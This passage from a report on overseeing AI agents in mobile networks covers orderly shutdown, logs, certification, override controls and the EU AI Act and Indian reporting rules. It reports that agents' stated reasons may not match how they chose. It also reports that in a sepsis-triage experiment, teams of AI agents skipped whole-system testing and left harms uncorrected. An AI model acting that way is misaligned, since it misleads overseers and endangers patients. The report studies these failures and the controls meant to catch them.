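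Suppose a phone receives the quay cell 3 dB more strongly than the inland cell. Before the change, it stays on the quay cell. After both commands, it moves to the inland cell and stays there. If someone stops the agent between the two commands, the two cells keep handing the phone back and forth. The emergency stop then causes a fault that neither the old nor the new settings would cause.

An orderly shutdown would involve refusing new tasks, completing or reversing the two unfinished ones, saving the logs and returning control to conventional rules. 3GPP's architecture group has agreed in principle on an override for AI in the 6G core, which would need a similar sequence.

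An orderly shutdown takes time, which an agent under an attacker's control could use to do more damage. The operator can avoid this by withdrawing the agent's permissions immediately and having separate software restore the settings. That software must not depend on the agent's cooperation or on the agent's record of what it has changed.

### After the change

Afterwards, the operator should be able to reconstruct what happened. For the harbour, a useful log would contain the agent's identity, version and permission, the twin's forecast, each command with its time, and the measured results. Software outside the agent should write the log at the point where commands enter the network, so a faulty agent cannot leave anything out.

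Such a log records actions but not reasons. The entry "offset changed by 6 dB at 10:04" does not show whether the agent compared the load of both cells or copied the change from the previous Saturday. The NGMN Alliance therefore also wants agents to explain their decisions. A language model can easily write "to relieve crowding at the quay", but this plausible explanation may have little to do with how the model chose the setting.

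Reviewers can test an explanation by rerunning the same agent in the twin with an empty quay. If it makes the same change, crowding was not the reason. They also need to check sources other than the log, because the agent's records will not show the ship if the agent had no data about it.

The review results then feed into the agent's trust score. Engineers cannot review every change in a large network, so an operator would have to concentrate on failures, unusual changes and a random sample of the rest.

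### The missing certificate

The alliance warns that if an agent learns during operation, it may later fail a certification it once passed. Suppose the harbour agent passes its test in March and then adjusts its behaviour after each market. By August it may make different decisions under the same name. Its underlying model may not have changed, because an agent can also learn by keeping notes on past results. An investigator would then need a copy of those notes as well as the version number.

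Operators could forbid learning in the live network and test each new version before installing it. That would make certificates more reliable, but the agent would adapt more slowly to changes such as a new building. The alliance considers the question unsettled.

Technical changes meant to leave an agent's behaviour alone can still alter it. Ferrag and colleagues compared models with compressed versions, which save memory by storing each number in fewer bits. Compression raised the score of Granite 4, a small model with 1 billion parameters, from 46.0% to 54.4%, but lowered that of a Llama model of the same size from 35.8% to 24.2%. A certificate for the original model therefore cannot cover the compressed one.

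The larger problem is that the industry has not agreed on what an agent must do to earn a certificate. The NGMN Alliance lists the missing parts, including common tests, performance indicators and rules for promoting an agent to more responsible work. It also mentions a "driver's licence" for agents, which is still under discussion.

An older proposal shows how much remains to be defined. ITU-T's *Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (2025) is not a standard, and its text dates from 2021. It describes six grades, from full trust to full distrust. A network with full trust may run itself in all situations until its next evaluation, while one that the operator "tends to trust" may do so in only a few. The document recommends giving evaluation results as percentages but does not state which percentages correspond to which grades. It also lets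 the operator's subjective judgement influence the decision. The evaluation would preferably take place in a digital twin, so errors in the twin could lead to errors in a certificate.

In October 2026, TM Forum and Accenture announced a "Trustworthy AI Governance Certification". According to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*, the two organisations will benchmark governance and trust procedures in telecoms. However, an operator with excellent procedures could still install an agent that fails in operation.

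### What the engineer on duty needs

The other main gap is in how people supervise the agents. The NGMN Alliance found that existing frameworks do not adequately cover how engineers receive warnings from agents, check and override their decisions, or tune the agents while they run. Many of the screens and controls for this work do not exist yet.

When an engineer gets an alarm about dropped calls at the quay, she needs to know what the agent has changed, how long she has to decide, and what the agent will do if she doesn't answer. If the agent continues by default, a missed message counts as approval, but stopping by default may leave a change half-finished.

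"Override" can also mean different things. It might cancel the last command in one supplier's system, after which the agent tries again a minute later, but pause the agent until someone restarts it in another. An engineer who works with both could easily choose the wrong action under pressure. The alliance fears that operators will each invent their own solutions and that their safety practices will be inconsistent.

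When the engineer tunes a limit, for example by lowering the permitted change from 6 to 4 decibels, the system should show whether the new limit applies to one cell, the harbour or the whole network, and when it expires. Otherwise a temporary correction could remain in place for years.

The alliance lists further gaps that affect oversight:

- Agents from different suppliers have no widely adopted common protocol or vocabulary. One might measure a cell's load by its number of phones and another by the capacity in use, so they could disagree about whether the same cell is crowded.
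- Operators have no standard way to manage an agent's identity and permissions when its work crosses from one part of the network to another.
- Nobody has established how many agents a task needs, or how to balance the quality of their reasoning against its cost.

The alliance cautions that its survey was not exhaustive and that other organisations may already be closing some of these gaps.

### TM Forum's demonstration

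In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) described TM Forum's aim as turning trust into proof. An operator should be able to prove what an agent did, why it did it and whether it stayed within its limits.

TM Forum's members had shown a version of this earlier in the year at DTW Ignite 2026, in a project called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks. "Zero trust" means that the system checks every request, even from software already inside the network. According to TM Forum, the demonstration verified agents' identities before admitting them, checked their actions against the policy as they ran, and recorded the whole process. The project won a TM Forum award for trustworthy AI.

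This was a showcase, not a deployment, and TM Forum names no live network on which the system ran. It also gives no figures for how many forbidden actions the system blocked, how many legitimate ones it stopped by mistake, or how much delay the checks added. Getting agents into supervised operation within hours remains a goal of the project.

The approach covers identity, permissions and logs well, and these are the controls an outsider can check most easily. Its weakness is that it can show an action was authorised without showing that the action was good. If the harbour agent sends −6 decibels and the policy allows that value, the system will record the change completely and accurately, even though the change is harmful.

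A second TM Forum project builds on the fault-management agents at Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. These agents work in a live network and cover the wireless, microwave and IP equipment that accounts for 80% of its incidents. TM Forum reports that Indosat repaired faults 20% faster and had 20% fewer major incidents. The project tries to prevent invented or incorrect commands by improving the data in the digital twin, training models on telecoms procedures and making the models' reasoning open to inspection.

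Those results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the controls work, only how the service performed. Indosat also retrained staff and reorganised its operations, which may have contributed to the results. To judge the safeguards, an operator would need to know how often an agent proposed a harmful action and how often a check stopped it. Neither project has published both numbers.

### Whether agents check one another

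The NGMN Alliance expects agents to work in teams, with a supervising agent that divides tasks among specialists and settles conflicts between them. Experiments suggest that agents in a team won't necessarily notice each other's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams could get more done than single agents and still behave less safely.

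Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one experiment, AI agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost.

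The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. They ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with the two less capable models.

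The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

None of the review arrangements consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

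The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software or try to correct harm they found. Differences in testing, finding harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure needs some caution because another AI model identified these behaviours from transcripts and knew each run's final result. In the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

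Assigning responsibility to one agent worked better. The researchers made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. In another version, the manager wrote a document with the safety requirements before dividing up the work. These are the estimated gains in the sepsis task across the five models:

| Arrangement | Share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
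|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points higher |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points higher, but possibly due to chance |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points higher |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points higher |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 32 points higher |

The experiments used only Claude models and no telecoms tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to networks, but the mechanism could. At the harbour, one agent might change handovers, a second tilt antennas and a third save energy. Each could complete its task correctly without any of them checking whether an emergency call from the quay still connects.

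Under the alliance's design, agents would refer difficult conflicts to a supervising agent, but requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap in the sepsis task. The successful safety lead had broad authority, whereas the alliance wants every agent to have as few permissions as possible. An operator could let a safety lead block any change and restore earlier settings, but not make new changes. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited powers, so operators would have to test whether it works as well.

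## How the EU AI Act and India's standards treat AI in networks

The NGMN Alliance's controls are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires several similar controls, including logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system, but only for AI systems classed as high-risk. Most models that run a mobile network will probably fall outside that class. India has no general AI law and combines voluntary standards with its existing telecoms, security and data rules.

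### When a mobile network counts as critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The European Commission's list of those services includes public communications networks, data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points. Each EU country had until July 2026 to decide which companies are "critical entities".

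The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that decision crucial, because an AI system would fall under point 2 only if a critical entity used it. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a national operator and unregulated at a small rival.

An operator does not have to tell its suppliers that it is a critical entity. The Commission suggests that suppliers can build products to the high-risk standard anyway, or that operators can require this in their contracts without giving the reason. This confidentiality protects sensitive information, but a supplier may not know whether the law applies to its own product, and a customer is even less likely to find out.

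The guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission (2026) acknowledged in the draft's introduction that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, which expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation.

### What a safety component is

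Recital 55 of the Act, part of the introductory text that explains its aims, describes safety components of critical infrastructure. These components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The recital's examples are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

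In July 2026 the EU amended the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, gives the reason: the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new articles, which now have to be read together with the recital and the draft guidelines:

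| Text | Test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(14) | The component's purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure endangers them | Binding |
| Article 6(1a) | A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component | Binding |
| Article 6(1b) | A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, despite Article 6(1a) | Binding |
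| Recital 55 | The component gives direct protection, and the infrastructure can function without it | Helps to interpret the articles |
| Draft guidelines | The system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and so prevents physical harm or damage | Not binding |

The draft guidelines are the narrowest of these texts. Their only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is fire alarm control. They exclude AI that predicts a network's load, optimises the network, adapts it to customers' needs or manages repair tickets. This would leave out nearly all the models that operators use today, such as those for handovers and energy saving.

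The Commission's reasoning suits water networks better than telephone networks. In its draft, the Commission accepts that a failure of an optimisation system may affect the availability of a service, but does not treat this as inherently harmful. In a mobile network, however, the loss of service is usually what causes the harm, as when Optus's emergency calls failed even though the equipment was physically intact.

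The draft also classes road systems as high-risk more readily than network systems. It counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances, though a network failure can stop people from calling an ambulance at all. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendments became law, so the final version may handle this better.

### Three network systems under the Act

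Suppose that a critical entity in the EU uses each of the following systems.

A model that steers traffic by moving phones from crowded cells to quieter ones is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to improve performance. It could still be high-risk under Article 6(1b) if its failure would endanger people. But if fixed rules give emergency calls priority, a bad decision would mostly slow data, and under the draft guidelines companies should take such backups into account. The classification could change if the model also decided how much capacity to reserve for emergency calls, because it would then serve a safety purpose too.

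Some companies in 3GPP propose an agent that reconfigures the core by combining network functions into new services. Its purpose is to run the network rather than protect anyone, so the draft guidelines would probably exclude it. But a wrong command could cut off emergency calls across a country, which is a strong argument for including it under Article 6(1b).

Recital 55, however, suggests that the agent is not high-risk, because it describes safety components as ones the infrastructure can function without. The more a network depends on the agent, the less the agent resembles such a component, even though its failure would do more damage. The recital cannot override the article, so a court could well decide that the agent is high-risk. Until one does, a supplier has a commercial reason to prefer the Commission's interpretation.

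The agent would stay in the same risk class even if an engineer had to approve its commands, because the European Commission classifies systems by their purpose. A supplier also could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents, because the draft treats agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system.

A system that detects when emergency calls are failing in one region and reroutes them is the most likely of the three to be high-risk. It is meant to reduce a risk to people's health, so it fits the definition in Article 3(14). It also fits recital 55, since ordinary calls would work without it. The draft's emphasis on physical integrity counts against it, because the system protects callers rather than cables or buildings. But the draft does include a translation tool for transport staff, which does not protect roads or rails either.

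A different rule, point 5(d) of Annex III, covers AI that helps emergency services. It makes AI systems high-risk if they classify emergency calls or decide which ones get an ambulance first.

Oddly, the law would probably regulate the safeguard but might not regulate the agent whose mistakes it corrects. An operator could avoid the duties by building the safeguard from fixed, human-written rules, which the Act does not normally treat as AI. That might be an improvement in this case, since a rule such as "if five emergency calls in a row fail, change the route" is easy to test.

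### AI inside phones and base stations

An AI system can also become high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, and EU law regulates phones and base stations as radio equipment. This could have affected the neural networks that compress channel reports, but the amendments exclude products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference, provided those risks do not affect health and safety. A compression model therefore has little chance of becoming high-risk this way, even if it runs in 10 million phones.

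### Duties for a high-risk system

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Usually the supplier is the provider and the operator is the deployer. An operator that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its life, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
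| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely | Assign trained staff with the authority to do this |
| Documents | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Follow the instructions for use |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its sale | Watch the system in use and warn the provider of risks |
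| Serious incidents | Investigate, and report to the national authority | Inform the provider immediately, then the authority |

Six months of logs need not be expensive to store. If the emergency-call system checks 10,000 cells every 10 seconds and writes 100 bytes per cell, it would produce 86.4 million records a day and about 1.6 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. Six months may be too short, though, for a fault that develops slowly. If staff discover in December that a model began to drift in March, the operator may already have deleted the first three months of evidence.

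Article 12 also leaves the content of these logs fairly open. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A network log could perhaps meet the requirement without recording who authorised the system to act, which an investigator would want to know.

Article 14 is more specific about human oversight. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system in a safe state. The safe stop matches the NGMN Alliance's orderly shutdown. Oversight must suit the system's autonomy and use, so the Act does not require a person to approve each decision.

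Suppliers have few technical standards to follow. A company that complies with a "harmonised" European standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

### Special rules for critical infrastructure

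Several public safeguards in the Act do not apply to AI under point 2:

- Providers register these systems with national authorities and not in the EU database, most of which is open to the public.
- Operators do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them.
- People whom a decision affects have no right under the Act to an explanation of the AI's role.
- National authorities supervise the systems, even when one company develops both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. The EU's AI Office supervises most other systems of that kind.

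Providers also check their own compliance, as they do for most uses in Annex III, so no outside body has to inspect the system before it goes on sale.

A public list of the AI systems that protect a network would help attackers, but keeping it secret leaves the national authority as almost the only outsider able to judge those systems. The authority needs engineers who understand both radio networks and AI, and it has to ask for the evidence because the provider's assessment does not automatically become public.

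An operator can also take on the provider's duties by accident. If it buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to protect emergency calls, it may have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier normally has to help with documents, known weaknesses and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, however, the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so operators have reason to check for that clause before they buy.

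### The dates now in force

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

| Date | What begins or changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after their sale |
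| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

Most systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator could therefore install a high-risk system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting these duties. Regular updates might end the exemption, but retraining that the supplier planned from the start may not count as a significant change.

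The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, well before the first commercial 6G networks open, so they will cover new high-risk systems in those networks from the start. This date is also six months before 3GPP freezes the 6G architecture, so companies will have time to include the logs and stop functions the Act requires, if they know which systems need them.

### Reporting a serious incident

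The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when providers of high-risk systems must report. The deadlines run from the day the provider learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of people's rights across several EU countries | 2 days |
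| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The word "irreversible" excludes most network failures. The draft's examples include a destroyed satellite, essential records that nobody can restore, and a key site that takes years to replace. Rogers, AT&T and Optus all restored service within about a day, so their outages would not have met this test even if a high-risk AI system had caused them. A failure might meet it if an agent destroyed every copy of the secret keys that match customers' SIM cards, because the operator would have to replace all the cards.

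Even a reversible outage may have to be reported if somebody dies. A senior official linked Optus's failure to three deaths, so a provider whose AI caused a similar failure would have had ten days to report it. The link can be indirect, but the provider has to establish that the death would probably not have happened without the malfunction. To do that, it needs good records of both the failed calls and the model.

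Providers must also inform the authority before they investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause of an incident. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and overwritten logs as possible alterations. This rule could conflict with the need to restore service quickly, since engineers normally begin by changing the configuration or reinstalling an older version. An operator can reduce the conflict by automatically saving a copy of the model, its settings and its inputs before every rollback.

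### What ordinary telecoms rules already require

The EU also has a cybersecurity law, NIS2, that covers telecoms operators whether or not they use AI. It defines an incident to include any event that compromises the availability of a service, so it covers more than attacks. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. EU telecoms law also requires operators to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available.

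The AI Act avoids some double reporting. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that where equivalent rules such as NIS2 apply, providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and would report other serious incidents under the equivalent rules.

Whether this exemption applies depends on which company is the provider. An operator that built its own agent is subject to NIS2 and could use the exemption. If the operator bought the agent from a software company outside NIS2, that company would still have to report a death or an irreversible disruption under the AI Act. Two identical failures could therefore be reported to different authorities, and neither authority would have a complete list.

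NIS2 gives authorities faster notice than the AI Act and covers many more failures. But it was not written to collect details such as which version of a model was running, what data it had been trained on or whether an engineer had approved its decision. An authority can ask for these details after an outage, but it will get useful answers only if the operator kept the records.

### India's voluntary standards

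India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has issued voluntary standards for AI. Its 2023 fairness standard has three steps: assessing the risk of bias, setting thresholds for the chosen measures, and testing the system against them. An operator could use it to check whether a model gives people with older phones worse service than the phones' limitations explain. A second standard covers robustness, meaning how well a system works when its inputs change or someone tries to manipulate it. A third defines a common structure for recording AI incidents in telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure.

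Common records matter because general AI incident databases contain little about networks. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that these databases rely mainly on news stories and voluntary submissions, so most of their cases concern products the public can see. The entries also often omit the root cause, the severity and the AI system's version. Agarwal and Nene separately proposed a standard record with fields for severity, causes and harms.

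These details would be useful if, for example, a traffic-steering model gradually gave older phones less capacity and their average data speed fell from 20 to 14 megabits per second over six months.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Traffic-steering model, version 4.2 |
| Cause | Training data from before the operator opened a new frequency band |
| Severity | Service 30% slower for 40,000 customers |
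| Harm | Unequal service, with no injury and no loss of personal data |

One such record might look like a local problem, but if five operators report the same cause for version 4.2, the supplier probably has a fault to correct everywhere. Connecting the reports requires the version field.

### The failures that Indian law misses

Agarwal, who works at the Department of Telecommunications, and Nene, of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, argue that Indian law has no place for this kind of failure. They examined three sets of rules:

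- **Telecoms security.** Rules from 2024 require operators to report a security incident within six hours, but define it as an event that puts telecoms cybersecurity at risk.
- **General cybersecurity.** Older rules cover damage to the availability of a service, so a complete outage caused by AI would count. A service that works badly would not.
- **Personal data.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires reports only when someone compromises personal data.

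The slow phones fall outside all three, because nobody attacked the network, the service never stopped and no data leaked. Agarwal and Nene's other examples include a model that reboots equipment at a busy hour, one that overlooks real hardware faults, and one that restores service to the wrong customers first after an outage. They also criticise the EU's threshold, because few of these failures would cause a "serious and irreversible" disruption.

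| Failure | NIS2 | EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Indian rules they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disconnects a whole region for ten hours | Report | Usually no report unless someone is seriously harmed | Report |
| An attacker manipulates a model but service continues | Report if it could cause severe disruption | Usually no report | Report within six hours |
| Drift slows older phones by 30% | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |

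Their argument is convincing for these three sets of rules, but Indian operators have other obligations too. The telecoms regulator, TRAI, sets benchmarks for quality of service, including dropped calls, so a large decline in quality could attract attention even without a law on AI. The decline would not necessarily show that a model was responsible, and an average could hide the effect on one group of customers.

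### Whether AI needs its own duties

Agarwal and Nene want India to require reports of high-risk AI failures, choose an existing government body to collect them, and standardise their format. They recommend adding these measures to telecoms regulation instead of waiting for a general AI law, an approach that other countries without such a law could copy.

Shared models are the best argument for compulsory reporting. An operator that uses a faulty model sees only its own part of the problem, while a regulator with reports from every operator could warn the others before the same fault reaches them. Voluntary databases are unlikely to provide that warning, because an operator that admits a failure may lose customers while its competitors learn from the report. Compulsory reporting removes much of that disadvantage because it applies to every operator.

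The argument against AI-specific duties is that customers need protection from failures whatever their cause. A rule limited to AI would not have covered the outages at Rogers, AT&T and Optus. It would also encourage companies to argue about whether a program is AI. In the first hours of an outage, the operator may not know whether a model, a wrong setting or a broken cable caused it. Agarwal and Nene themselves acknowledge that the causes of AI failures are unusually hard to find.

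Their definition of an incident could also produce too many reports. It covers any event in which AI leads to "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", with no minimum level of harm. At network scale, even a very accurate model makes thousands of mistakes a day, most of them harmless. A regulator would need a threshold, such as a 20% loss of speed for at least 10,000 customers over a week. This would cover the slow phones but not a mistake that the model corrects a second later.

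Regulators might get much of the benefit with less effort by adding a few questions to the outage reports that operators already submit. These could ask which automated changes preceded the failure, which software versions made them, and who authorised them. The questions would apply to all software, so operators would not have to decide what counts as AI before reporting. Slow declines in service would need a separate reporting threshold, because operators file these reports only after an outage.
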